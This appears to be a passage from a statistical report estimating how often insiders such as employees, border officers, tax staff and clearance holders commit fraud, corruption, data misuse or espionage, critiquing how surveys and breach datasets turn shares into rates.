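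Tips exposed 43% of the detected frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. The share of all frauds that tips expose is lower, at 17% if employers detect 40% of frauds and about 4% if they detect 10%. Customers and vendors supplied about a third of the tips, presumably often because they had noticed a strange invoice or a missing payment. Customers lose no money when a guardian copies a key, so they would probably be less likely to notice and report it.

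ACFE's figures on tips also contain a denominator error. In the 2026 edition, ACFE states that employees at organisations with fraud-awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that led to detection, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations in the study offered such training, so they would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if training had no effect. Dividing each share of tips by the matching share of organisations gives 1.06 (71 ÷ 67) with training and 0.88 (29 ÷ 33) without, so tips were about 1.2 times as common per case where staff had training.

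### Cases that never reach a conviction

The examiners know what happened after an investigation, which makes the survey a rare source on how often employers keep quiet. In 2008, victim organisations referred 69% of cases to law enforcement. By 2026 the share had fallen to 54%, the lowest in the series. The starting point is not quite comparable, since ACFE surveyed only examiners in the United States and its territories that year. In 2010, the first global edition, the share was 64%, so the like-for-like fall is about ten percentage points. (One passage in the 2018 edition says that 58% to 69% of cases were never referred. The chart it cites shows that these are the shares that *were* referred.)

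In 2026, ACFE asked why organisations had not gone to the police. 51% of respondents said internal discipline was sufficient, 35% cited fear of bad publicity, and 20% cited a private settlement. Respondents could give more than one reason. In 2018, fear of publicity was the most common reason, at 38%, compared with 33% for internal discipline.

Of the cases that organisations referred in 2026, 48% ended in a plea of guilty or no contest and 24% in a conviction at trial. Prosecutors declined 14%, and courts acquitted in 2%. The share of investigated cases that ended in a plea or conviction is therefore:

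0.54 × 0.72 ≈ 0.39

About 61% of these frauds led to no conviction, even though an examiner had finished the investigation and was reasonably sure who did it. A researcher with a database of every conviction would have to multiply the count by about 2.6 to estimate the number of detected cases, and that estimate would still exclude undetected fraud.

The earlier 3% estimate for CERT's file assumed five steps with an even chance each, and the 39% can replace the first three. If the remaining two steps, a public record and a researcher who finds it, still had an even chance each, about 10% of detected cases would enter the file. CERT also accepts civil judgments against insiders, but these add little. Organisations sued in 25% of cases and won a judgment in 43% of those suits, which is 11% of all cases, and many of those cases also led to convictions. In the 2024 edition, 27% of cases led to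 a civil suit and 23% led to both a suit and a criminal referral.

The 39% is probably too high for insiders in general. In 2024 ACFE found a median loss of $250,000 in referred cases and $63,000 in the others, so a survey of each examiner's largest case will overstate how often employers call the police. Also, 17% of the 2026 respondents worked for law enforcement agencies, whose cases had by definition reached the authorities. If all of those cases count as referrals, about 45% of the other examiners' cases were referred and roughly 32% ended in a conviction.

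A falling referral rate can also make crime appear to fall. The same multiplication for 2018 gives about 42%. If detected fraud had stayed constant between 2018 and 2026, convictions would still have dropped by about 8%.

When employers don't report fraud, offenders also keep clean records. In 2026, 8% of offenders resigned by agreement or on request, 8% reached a settlement, and 4% received no punishment, compared with 12% among owners and executives. Only 4% of offenders had a previous fraud conviction, but ACFE noted in 2018 that the true number of repeat offenders is probably higher, partly because settlements are usually confidential.

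Employers therefore have less to find when they run background checks. They had checked 64% of the offenders in the 2026 edition before hiring them, and 88% of those checks turned up nothing suspicious. Checks may still prevent some fraud, since applicants rejected after a bad check had no chance to commit fraud at that employer and so do not appear in the survey.

### Comparisons without a headcount

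The series is most useful for comparing detected frauds with each other. In 2026, frauds by ordinary employees had a median loss of $50,000 and lasted 8 months, while those by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months. ACFE also found in earlier editions that frauds by people with more authority cost more and last longer. The largest-case rule inflates both groups' losses, perhaps unequally, but is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. Theft of cash on hand typically lasted 9 months and financial statement fraud 24 months, which is useful for deciding how often to inspect different records. About half the cases involved more than one offender, so the reports also suggest where to look for collusion.

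Comparisons between organisations with and without a particular control are harder to interpret. Frauds at organisations with surprise audits lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months elsewhere. The audits may well have cut frauds short. They may also have exposed small, recent frauds that other organisations never discover, which would lower the median without shortening any fraud. Larger organisations are also much more likely to conduct surprise audits, so company size may account for some of the difference.

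Trends between editions can reflect changes in who answers the survey. Corruption appeared in 27% of cases in 2008 and 45% in 2026, but the 2008 survey covered only examiners in the United States. The 2026 survey included cases from Southern Asia, 67% of which involved corruption.

The ACFE reports don't give a rate per employee because ACFE, like CERT, does not count how many employees could have offended. In the 2026 edition, 279 offenders worked in operations and only 7 in internal audit, the department whose work is closest to that of a guardian. Internal auditors may be unusually honest, or there may be few of them. The count may also be low because internal auditors made up 22% of the respondents and may be slower to suspect their own colleagues.

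Rates calculated with denominators from the reports themselves differ by a factor of more than 30,000. In 2024 ACFE put the global workforce at 3.55 billion. Dividing the 2024 edition's 1,921 cases by 21 months of work by that many people gives about 0.3 cases per million person-years, a third of the figure from CERT's file. In the 2026 edition's statistics, 459 cases come from organisations with fewer than 100 employees. One offender in such an organisation is more than 1% of its staff, but the survey includes only organisations that had a fraud.

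ACFE could get much closer to a recorded rate by asking a few more questions. In 2026, 59% of respondents worked in-house, investigating fraud for a single employer. They could report how many cases they had completed in the period and how many people their employer had. As with IIDES, the count would also have to include employers with no cases, so examiners who had found no fraud would need to respond too.

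## Breach datasets and surveys of organisations

Fraud examiners mostly deal with stolen money and assets. When an insider takes data instead, the case is more likely to reach a security firm, a cyber insurer or the police. The US telecoms company Verizon pools records from almost a hundred such organisations every year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 31,861 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts 22,625 of them as breaches, meaning that data definitely reached someone with no right to it.

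Verizon's best-known percentages are shares of these breaches, so they omit insiders who disclose no data, such as an inspector who takes a bribe to approve a tampered chip.

### Malicious insiders and careless ones

Internal actors were involved in 12% of the breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, but most of them had made mistakes. Errors such as sending files to the wrong person caused 1,750 breaches. "Privilege misuse", the deliberate abuse of legitimate access, accounted for 766, or 3.4% of the total. Its share was 7% and 8% in the two previous reports, according to Verizon.

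Most of the misuse also falls short of compromise. In 60% of these breaches the motive was convenience, as when an employee who wants to work from home emails company files to a personal account. Money was a motive in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. Because one breach can have several motives, at most about 41% of the misuse breaches involved money, espionage or a grudge. That is about 310 cases, or 1.4% of all breaches, if the cases with unknown motives resemble the rest. The records often lack detail, and the breakdown of offenders by job covers only 89 of the 766 cases.

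Verizon classes former employees as external, so some of the 88% of breaches it attributes to outsiders may be the work of people whose access should have ended when they left. Former staff and contractors made up most of the attackers in Keeney and colleagues' sabotage study.

### Why a share is not a rate

Suppose a million employees commit 100 breaches in a year and outsiders commit 900. Insiders account for 10% of the breaches, and their rate is 1 per 10,000 person-years. The next year, the employees again commit 100 breaches, but outsiders commit 1,800. The insider share falls to 5.3%, while the insider rate is still 1 per 10,000 person-years.

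Something similar happened between Verizon's last two reports. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites 9,891 breaches in the 2025 report that involved neither error nor misuse. The equivalent figure in the 2026 report is 20,023. Errors made up 12% of the 2025 total and misuse 7%, so the 9,891 must be about 81% of it. The total was therefore about 12,200 breaches, of which about 850 involved misuse.

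| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches without error or misuse | 9,891 | 20,023 |
| Privilege misuse breaches | about 850 | 766 |
| Privilege misuse as a share of all breaches | 7% | 3% |

The number of misuse breaches fell by about a tenth, but their share fell by half. If errors and misuse had both stayed at their 2025 levels, the misuse share would still have dropped to 3.8%.

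The count of other breaches doubled partly because Verizon added contributors and gathered more data in bulk on ransomware groups and on extortion and espionage campaigns, which are mostly the work of outsiders. Verizon also attributes some of the decline in misuse to changes in who contributes and how well they can detect malicious insiders. Its margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, accounts only for chance, not for differences between the breaches that contributors see and those they don't.

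Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. Internal actors account for 12% of finance's 1,300 breaches and 5% of manufacturing's 2,713, or about 156 and 136 breaches. These counts are nearly equal, so the percentages exaggerate the difference between the industries. Manufacturing's percentage is lower mainly because it has many more breaches by outsiders. As with CERT's sector shares, calculating a rate per employee would also require headcounts.

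In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against this mistake. He explains that ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but this does not mean an organisation has a 48% chance of an attack, because the figure covers only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and had it reported.

Verizon gives one figure with a headcount, but it measures exposure to blackmail. NetClean, a company that detects illicit material on work computers, has its software on almost 270,000 machines. About 1 in 500 employees had used a work device to view compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content. That would be roughly 540 people if each machine had one user. Nobody knows how many of them ever received a threat or gave in to one. The figure also misses anyone whose secrets, debts or vulnerable relatives leave no trace on an office computer.

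Verizon tried counting offenders instead of victims for one group, North Korean IT workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs abroad. Employers do not have to disclose that they have hired one. Verizon estimates that the scheme has used about 15,000 identities, with three to five per worker, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers. It stresses that this calculation is rough. These workers deceive their employer from the first day, so a rate that covers only honest recruits who later turn would exclude them.

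### How "at least one incident" depends on headcount

Unlike Verizon's dataset, a survey of organisations can include employers that had no incident. CERT and partners including the US Secret Service ran the US State of Cybercrime survey from 2004 to 2018. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) charts the results of 13 surveys, in which between 34% and 55% of organisations had experienced an insider incident. The most recent figure is 45%.

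These percentages are high partly because organisations have many employees. If incidents are independent and every employee has the same rate, the chance that an organisation has at least one in a year is:

share with at least one incident = 1 − e^(−rate × headcount)

At a rate of 1 incident per 10,000 person-years, the results would be:

| Employees | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
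|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

The workforce is equally honest in every row. A survey that recruited larger companies than it had the year before would therefore show a rise in insider incidents even if employees were no less honest.

Turning the formula round gives a rate from a survey result:

rate = −ln(1 − share) ÷ headcount

If the 45% refers to a single year and every respondent had 500 employees, the rate would be 0.598 ÷ 500, or about 12 incidents per 10,000 person-years. If every respondent had 10,000 employees, it would be about 0.6 per 10,000. The assumed headcount therefore changes the rate twentyfold, while moving from the lowest survey result to the highest almost doubles it. An analyst would learn more from the respondents' headcounts than from another year of percentages.

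The formula also underestimates the average when organisations differ in how many incidents they have. Suppose half have none and the other half average 2.3 a year. About 90% of the second half would have at least one, so the survey would again show 45%. The true average would be 1.15 incidents per organisation, but the formula gives 0.6. But Osterritter defines insider threat to include unintentional acts. If respondents did the same, the rate of deliberate incidents is lower than either calculation suggests.

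Small surveys of specialists can produce even higher percentages. In Deloitte's *Insider risk management in Canada* (2025), 73% of participating organisations had an insider incident within 12 months. Only 32 organisations took part, and Deloitte counted accidents and negligence as well as malice. About 41% reported malicious incidents, but the percentages in that breakdown fit 17 respondents rather than 32, so the 41% probably represents seven organisations. The survey was aimed at people who manage insider risk, and organisations that employ such people may have more incidents or may notice more of them.

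### The Ponemon cost studies

The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, publishes an average number of incidents per organisation, which looks much closer to a rate. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), the 354 organisations in the latest study averaged 25.4 insider incidents in 2025. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the study. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives a total of 7,490 incidents, or only about 21 per organisation.

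Negligence accounted for 13.8 of the 25.4 incidents. The other 11.6 were caused by either malicious insiders or outsiders who stole an employee's login. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) confirms that such thefts count as insider incidents. An employee whose password was stolen has not betrayed anyone, so the number of compromises must be lower than 11.6.

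Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), sponsored by ObserveIT and IBM, required each of its 354 organisations to have experienced at least one material insider event. That is reasonable for a study of what incidents cost, but it means the study's average incident count cannot describe organisations in general. If only 45% of organisations have any insider incidents, and those average 25.4, the average across all organisations is 11.4. The requirement also sets a minimum rate for small employers. A company with 500 staff needs at least one incident to qualify, so its rate in the study must be at least 20 per 10,000 person-years.

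The 2020 edition has enough detail for a rough rate of malicious incidents. Its 204 organisations reported 4,716 incidents, of which 1,105 involved criminal or malicious insiders, or 5.4 per organisation. Half the organisations had more than 5,000 employees. Using the midpoint of each size band, and 100,000 for companies above 75,000, the average headcount comes to about 16,000. The rate is then:

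5.4 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 3.4 malicious incidents per 10,000 person-years

If 55% of comparable organisations had no incidents, the rate across the whole group would be about 1.5. That rate still counts incidents rather than people, and one employee may cause several.

The counts also depend less on headcount than would be expected for incidents that employees cause. In the 2020 study, every organisation reported between 1 and 45 incidents, although some had 150 times as many staff as others. If each employee carried the same risk, a company of 75,000 would have about 150 times as many incidents as one of 500. Headcount explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Large companies may have better controls, but the counts may also reflect how many incidents a security team can handle or remember.

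The Ponemon Institute calls its sampling methods "not scientific" and says that margins of error cannot be applied. It also believes that its sample leans towards companies with mature security programmes, which probably detect more incidents than others do. The same list of limitations gives the number of participating companies as 507 instead of 204, so it may have been copied from another study without being checked.

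### Official surveys and the weight of a few answers

The UK government surveys a representative sample of organisations, whether or not they have had an incident. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. In the previous 12 months, 43% of the businesses had identified a breach or attack, usually a fraudulent email. Only 1% had identified unauthorised access to files or networks by staff, "even if accidental". The share was 3% among medium businesses and 6% among large ones.

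| Survey | Participants | Event | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | 354 organisations recruited as victims | Material insider event | 100% |
| Deloitte | 32 Canadian organisations | Insider incident, including accidents | 73% |
| State of Cybercrime | US organisations, 13 surveys | Insider incident | 34–55% |
| DSIT, large businesses | 155 UK businesses | Unauthorised access by staff | 6% |
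| DSIT, all businesses | 2,112 UK businesses | Unauthorised access by staff | 1% |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. A clerk who emails a customer list to the wrong address has caused an insider incident in Deloitte's sense, but has not gained unauthorised access to anything. The same is true of a guardian who misuses a key they are allowed to hold. Even so, a sample that includes ordinary employers gives a much lower figure than one made up of victims or specialists.

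The formula for "at least one" can also convert the UK shares into rates. For large businesses with 1,000 employees, 6% implies about 0.6 incidents per 10,000 person-years. For medium businesses with 100 employees, 3% implies about 3. A business with five employees and a 1% chance of an incident would have a rate of 20. The rate may be higher at small firms because staff are less closely supervised, but mistaken answers would produce the same pattern. If 1 respondent in 200 reports an incident by mistake, whatever the size of the firm, those errors add 10 incidents per 10,000 person-years at a firm of five and only 0.05 at a firm of 1,000.

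Mistakes in survey answers do not cancel out when the event is rare. If 0.5% of businesses had an incident and 0.5% of the others report one in error, the survey shows about 1%, twice the true figure. The false reports would be offset only if every business that had an incident forgot it. The sample is also small. Ignoring the survey's weighting, 6% of 155 large businesses is only about nine respondents, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

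Totals are even more sensitive than shares to a few extreme answers. DSIT estimates that 267,000 UK businesses were victims of cyber crime within the year. The median victim experienced three crimes, but the mean was 19 because a few reported very large numbers. Using the mean, DSIT estimates 5.19 million crimes, whereas the total would be about 800,000 if every victim had experienced the median number. Only around 400 businesses in the sample were victims, so if all answers carried equal weight, a single respondent who answered 2,000 would raise the mean by five and the national total by about 1.3 million. Surveys that ask organisations how many dishonest employees they caught will have the same problem, with far fewer victims to average over.

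In the UK survey, 81% of businesses that identified a breach or attack told their directors, 62% kept an internal record and 40% reported their most disruptive case to anyone outside the organisation. The 40% covers reports to any outside body, so the share that reported to the police can be no higher. Most of these cases involved fraudulent emails, and staff access was the most disruptive event for fewer than 0.5% of affected businesses. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often employers report insiders, whom they may prefer to dismiss quietly, as in many of the ACFE's fraud cases.

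### Mandatory reporting

Mandatory reporting laws could in principle remove an employer's choice about whether to report an incident. The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations apply to essential services such as energy, water, transport and healthcare, and to some digital providers. Operators must report any incident that significantly affects the continuity of their service. GCHQ, the intelligence agency which collects the reports centrally, is exempt from freedom of information law, so Ali and Hicks sent 22 requests to sector regulators and related agencies.

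Ali and Hicks found 103 reports for 2024, of which 30 concerned cyber security. The energy department had received no reports. In the 12 months to August 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, recorded 89 incidents it considered significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks conclude that around two-thirds of such incidents may escape the NIS Regulations.

Two-thirds is a rough figure, because nobody has matched the 30 reports to the 89 incidents. As Ali and Hicks acknowledge, the centre also deals with organisations outside the regulations and uses different thresholds, which would make the real gap smaller. But some of the 30 reports may concern incidents that the centre did not consider significant, which would make the gap larger. Five of the 30 reports came from Scottish health boards affected by a single breach at one supplier, so the number of separate events was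 at most 26.

The bigger limitation for insider cases is that the duty to report depends on disruption to a service. Someone who copies a signing key or passes a tampered device interrupts no service, so the employer may have nothing to report even after catching them. A bill that the UK government introduced in November 2025 would extend the definition of an incident to events "capable of having" an adverse effect. That could cover a stolen key before anyone used it, but employers would still have no duty to report a theft they had not noticed.

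Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. The estimate comes from comparing two US datasets, one of more than 30,000 cyber insurance policies and any claims on them, and the other of more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents. For companies of a given revenue, the researchers divided the frequency of claims by the frequency of public incidents, so a ratio of 33 would mean that about 3% of incidents become public.

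The ratio can exceed 100 for companies with low revenue, but it approaches one for the largest, whose incidents nearly all become public. The list of companies also contained far more very small firms than the US census does, which makes public incidents at such firms look rarer than they are. The 3% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular employer, especially a large chip manufacturer.

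Insurance claims are a better benchmark than news reports, but they also exclude anything the company never detected or chose not to claim for. The 3% is therefore an estimate of the reporting probability and leaves the detection probability unknown. The researchers gave separate results for hacking, social engineering and ransomware, but not for insiders. They suggest that hacking becomes public more often than ransomware because US laws require companies to disclose stolen personal data. A bribed inspector steals no personal data, so those laws would not require disclosure of the case. Multiplying the known bribery cases by 33 would apply a correction that nobody has tested on bribery.

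## Workforces with a known headcount: border officers, tax staff and cleared personnel

For a few US government workforces, official sources give both the number of offenders and the number of employees. Dividing offenders by employees gives a recorded rate, without the guesses about company size that the surveys of organisations require.

### Border officers

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at ports of entry and patrols the land between them. Its officers resemble people who guard a technical safeguard, because one officer acting alone can let through what everyone else is trying to stop. KESQ's *Ex-San Diego CBP officer sentenced to 9 years* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a court sentenced a former San Diego officer to nine years in prison for taking bribes to let vehicles carrying drugs through inspection lanes. He had shared his working hours and lane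 assignments.

CBP defines corruption as misusing the knowledge, access or authority of the job for personal gain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the agency's corruption cases with its headcount in GAO's *Border Security* (2012). The last column below divides one by the other:

| Fiscal year | Employees | Arrested or indicted for corruption | Rate per 10,000 person-years |
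|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 42,409 | 27 | 6.4 |
| 2006 | 43,545 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 2007 | 47,606 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 2008 | 52,543 | 21 | 4.0 |
| 2009 | 58,600 | 29 | 4.9 |
| 2010 | 58,724 | 18 | 3.1 |
| 2011 | 59,820 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 2012 | 60,591 | 12 | 2.0 |
| All years | 423,838 person-years | 144 | 3.4 |

The average is based on 144 cases, so allowing for chance alone, it could lie between about 2.9 and 4.0. The yearly rates vary more than chance would produce, perhaps because one investigation can lead to several arrests, so a single year is a poor guide to the average.

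Of the 144 people, 103 had allegedly committed what CBP calls "mission-compromising" corruption, such as smuggling drugs or selling immigration documents, a rate of 2.4 per 10,000. The other 41 cases include theft of government property and looking up personal associates in a government database. By October 2012, courts had convicted 125 of the 144, or 87%. That is more than twice the share in the ACFE's survey, partly because GAO counted only people who had been arrested or indicted.

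The denominator for the whole CBP workforce includes office staff who never inspect a vehicle. Between fiscal 2006 and 2011, CBP had 105 corruption cases and about 226,000 person-years of work by officers and Border Patrol agents. If all 105 cases involved officers or agents, their rate was 4.7 per 10,000 person-years, compared with 3.3 for the whole workforce in the same years.

Arrests also come later than the compromises they reveal. In 2007 investigators arrested an officer in El Paso for a marijuana conspiracy that had run since June 2003, when the workforce was probably smaller. Matching each arrest to the headcount in the year the offence began would therefore raise the rate somewhat. CBP's Office of Field Operations reported that this officer may have sought the job to smuggle. Infiltrators should be counted when estimating how often officers are corrupt, but not when estimating how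 often honest recruits become corrupt.

*Newly Obtained Records*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), covers a longer period, using an internal CBP list that POGO obtained under freedom of information law. Between October 2004 and March 2018, 210 employees were arrested on corruption charges, all but three of them port officers or Border Patrol agents. Adding five and a half years at about 60,000 staff to GAO's headcounts gives roughly 754,000 person-years, so the rate is 2.8 per 10,000 person-years.

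Subtracting GAO's 144 cases leaves 66 arrests after fiscal 2012, or about 2.0 per 10,000. (GAO also counted people who were indicted but not arrested, so the later rate may be slightly higher.) The fall from 3.4 is too large to be chance. CBP had stopped expanding rapidly by then, and from October 2012 every applicant for an officer's or agent's job took a polygraph test, so its staff may have become more honest. But investigators may instead have caught a smaller share of offenders, or both may have happened. According to HSToday, an advisory panel reported in 2015 that CBP had lacked an adequately staffed internal affairs office since the agency was created in 2003.

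Even the higher rate comes from a period of weak checks. CBP is supposed to reinvestigate officers and agents every five years, but GAO found that it did few reinvestigations between fiscal 2006 and 2010 because it was busy hiring. James Tomsheck, a former head of CBP's internal affairs, says in POGO's *13 CBP Employees Arrested for Corruption This Administration* that the scope of corruption "remains unknown" because officers probably hesitate to report one another. A rate for the 2020s would have to come from CBP's own annual reports, such as *Report on Internal Investigations and Employee Accountability, Fiscal Year 2022*, and would again need to separate corruption from other misconduct.

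### One workforce, five rates

That separation matters because CBP staff get into trouble for many reasons. The discipline figure below comes from The Washington Times (2018) and the others from GAO's counts:

| Event | Fiscal years | Rate per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation against an officer or agent | 2006–2011 | about 1,290 |
| Formal discipline | 2017 | about 300 |
| Arrest for misconduct | 2005–2012 | 51 |
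| Arrest or indictment for corruption | 2005–2012 | 3.4 |
| Mission-compromising corruption | 2005–2012 | 2.4 |

The allegations range from drug smuggling to losing a badge. Of the 2,170 arrests for misconduct, 2,153 were for offences unrelated to the job, such as domestic violence or drunk driving. Reading the misconduct figure, about 0.5% of staff a year, as a corruption rate would overstate corruption fifteenfold.

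A headcount also shows whether allegations are rising faster than the workforce. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that allegations had historically risen sharply after rapid hiring, according to POGO. Allegations against CBP officers and agents rose by 62% between fiscal 2006 and 2011, but the number of officers and agents grew by 38%, so allegations per head rose by only 17%.

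### Tax staff

Employees of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can often open tax records they have no work reason to read, such as those of an ex-spouse, a neighbour or a celebrity. Doing so wilfully has been a federal crime since 1997. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) investigates suspected cases, and IRS managers then decide whether a violation occurred. Mistyping a taxpayer number does not count as a violation.

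GAO's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022) covers cases the IRS closed between fiscal 2012 and 2021. One division had about 37,000 employees, or about 42% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 88,000 staff, or about 881,000 person-years over the decade.

| Outcome | Cases | Rate per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Closed investigation of wilful access | 1,694 | 19 |
| Confirmed wilful access | 462 | 5.2 |
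| Employee left before a decision | 380 | 4.3 |
| Confirmed unauthorised disclosure | 49 | 0.6 |
| Case accepted for prosecution | 35 | 0.4 |

The IRS closed the remaining 852 investigations as unsubstantiated, meaning it found no proof, though some of those employees may have been guilty. The 380 employees who left before their cases were decided create more uncertainty. If 35% of them were guilty, the same proportion that managers confirmed in the cases they decided, the rate of confirmed access would rise from 5.2 to 6.8. If all of them were guilty, it would rise to 9.6. IRS policy generally requires managers to propose dismissal for a violation, so guilty employees have a good reason to resign first.

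Most of these violations are probably less serious than selling a key. The disclosure cases are closer to a compromise, but their rate of 0.6 per 10,000 is a minimum. GAO found 1,229 cases with some kind of disclosure issue but could confirm only 204 as involving tax information.

Newer figures give a similar rate of investigation. TIGTA's *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information, Investigating Unauthorized Access* (2024) reports 1,028 investigated cases between October 2017 and July 2023. At the end of that period, 86,290 active employees had access to sensitive systems. If that number had been constant, the rate would be about 21 investigations per 10,000 person-years. Prosecutors had accepted or were still considering only six cases.

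GAO's count of employee cases also excludes contractors, and a contractor was responsible for the best-known recent leak. In January 2024 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for giving thousands of tax returns to news organisations. In July 2023, 5,066 active contractors had access to sensitive systems. One leaker among them would amount to about 2 per 10,000 over a single year, but that rate would be far too high because it is based on one case picked for its notoriety.

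In GAO's data, employees with less than six years at the IRS made up 22% of the workforce but committed about 16% of the confirmed access violations. Those with 21 years or more also committed fewer than their share. Mid-career employees therefore had a higher rate of confirmed violations than newer or longer-serving staff. One division had 42% of the staff but 58% of the cases, which IRS officials attribute to how many of its employees handle tax records.

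### What logging changes

IRS systems record which employee opened which taxpayer's file. The logs go to a central store, where analysts at the IRS and TIGTA search them for suspicious access. Few employers can check so directly whether employees misused their access, so this kind of misuse is presumably more likely to be detected than most insider offences.

Better logging doesn't necessarily raise the recorded rate, because it may also deter staff. Suppose 20 in 10,000 employees browse records without authorization in a year and investigators detect 30% of them, for a recorded rate of 6 per 10,000. If new software doubles detection to 60% and the fear of being caught halves the underlying rate to 10 per 10,000, the recorded rate is still 6.

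The history of the IRS does not show which effect is stronger. According to the IRS, it began analysing its access logs for browsing after concerns arose in 1993, but the published case counts begin long afterwards. Collecting logs also does little if nobody reads them, and in 2006 an inspector general's report, *Increased Managerial Attention Is Needed to Ensure Taxpayer Accounts Are Monitored*, expressed "little confidence" that managers were detecting unauthorised access. Cases rose from 115 in 2020 to 123 in 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024), but chance alone could easily produce an increase of eight.

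A fairer test would compare offices whose systems joined the central log store at different times, and separate cases that began with a log from those that began with a tip. If log-based cases rose as each system joined while tip-based cases stayed level, better detection would probably explain the rise, whereas a fall in tip-based cases would suggest deterrence.

Logs are also more useful for detecting browsing than bribery. An employee who opens a neighbour's return leaves a suspicious entry, while one who sells a file from their assigned work leaves an ordinary one. TIGTA's investigators also had trouble tracing data moved to a place without access logs or sent through personal email. A log of a guardian's approvals would have the same weakness as logs of file access, because a bribed approval and an honest one can produce identical entries.

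Sudden staff cuts make it harder to choose a denominator. The number of IRS employees fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to TIGTA (2025). A hundred violations would be 9.7 per 10,000 employees using the January headcount and 13.0 using the May one. Employees on leave who still have access also belong in the denominator. TIGTA found that in June 2025, about 17,000 of nearly 21,500 employees on administrative leave could still use the IRS network, and over 14,000 could still use at least one sensitive system.

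### Cleared personnel

People with a US security clearance are allowed to see classified information. The US defence department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a file of Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in the file up to 2015.

The rule for inclusion is broader than CERT's. It covers people who defected, died before trial, received immunity or were allowed to retire, if there is clear evidence that they spied or tried to. It also covers leaking to the press, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, stealing trade secrets and exporting illegally. Most of the 209, however, passed or tried to pass national security information to a foreign government.

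The denominator is much less certain than the numerator. The number of people with clearances peaked at 5.1 million in fiscal 2013 and had fallen to just over 4 million by fiscal 2016, according to POGO's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*. *Eligibility for Federal Gov’t Security Clearances Fell 6% in FY 2015* (Edwards, 2016) gives 4,249,053 for October 2015. Nobody had produced a comprehensive count before 2010, according to a report quoted in Judicial Watch's *Top Secret Government Bigger Than Ever*, so any figure for most of the period is a guess.

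If 4 million people held clearances in each of the 69 years, the total is 276 million person-years, and the 209 cases amount to 0.76 per million person-years. But 62 of the 209 people held no clearance when they began, and the status of nine is unknown. Excluding both groups leaves 138 people and a rate of 0.5 per million person-years, or 0.005 per 10,000. The rate would be 1.0 per million if the average was 2 million clearance holders, and 0.4 per million if it was 5 million.

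Twelve of the 62 had once had access themselves. Ten of them relied on their memory of classified information, and two had kept documents to sell after their access ended. Including these 12 barely changes the rate, though a strict calculation would then add former clearance holders to the denominator. Another 21 were accomplices of someone with access, such as Gwendolyn Myers, who helped her husband spy for Cuba by transcribing the notes he brought home from the State Department.

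Herbig groups the cases by the year in which the spying began. With the same assumption of 4 million holders, the rates are:

| Spying began | People in the file | Held a clearance | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 0.36 |

The 1980s stand out partly because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. Authorities intercepted 39% of that decade's offenders before they passed anything, compared with 9% of the earlier group. But successful espionage also rose. Among people who succeeded in passing information, with or without a clearance, about 4.5 a year began spying in the 1980s, compared with fewer than two a year before and since.

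The rate since 1990 is probably too low because some of the people who began spying in those years had not been found by 2015. The case of Marta Velazquez shows how long discovery and disclosure can take. Cuba recruited her in 1983, and she later worked for several US government agencies. The FBI learned of her in 2002 and prosecutors indicted her in 2004, but the indictment became public only in 2013. A researcher using open sources would have missed her for 11 years after the government identified her.

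Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the government has not made public, and still more that nobody has uncovered. Foreign archives have exposed some further spies. If there were one secret case for every public one, the rate would double to about 1 per million. Classified cases are therefore unlikely to change the rate's order of magnitude, unless agencies settle nearly all cases in secret.

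### How long the spies lasted

Of the 209 people, 54 never managed to pass any information. Another 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for one to five years, and 56 (36% of those who passed information) for five years or more. Ana Montes, whom her friend Velazquez had recruited, reported to Cuba for 17 years from inside US intelligence.

If the spies in the longest group were active for an average of 12 years, the mean for all 209 would be about 4.2 years. At 0.5 cases per million person-years, that implies a prevalence of about 2 per million, or eight active spies at a time among 4 million clearance holders, counting only those who were eventually exposed.

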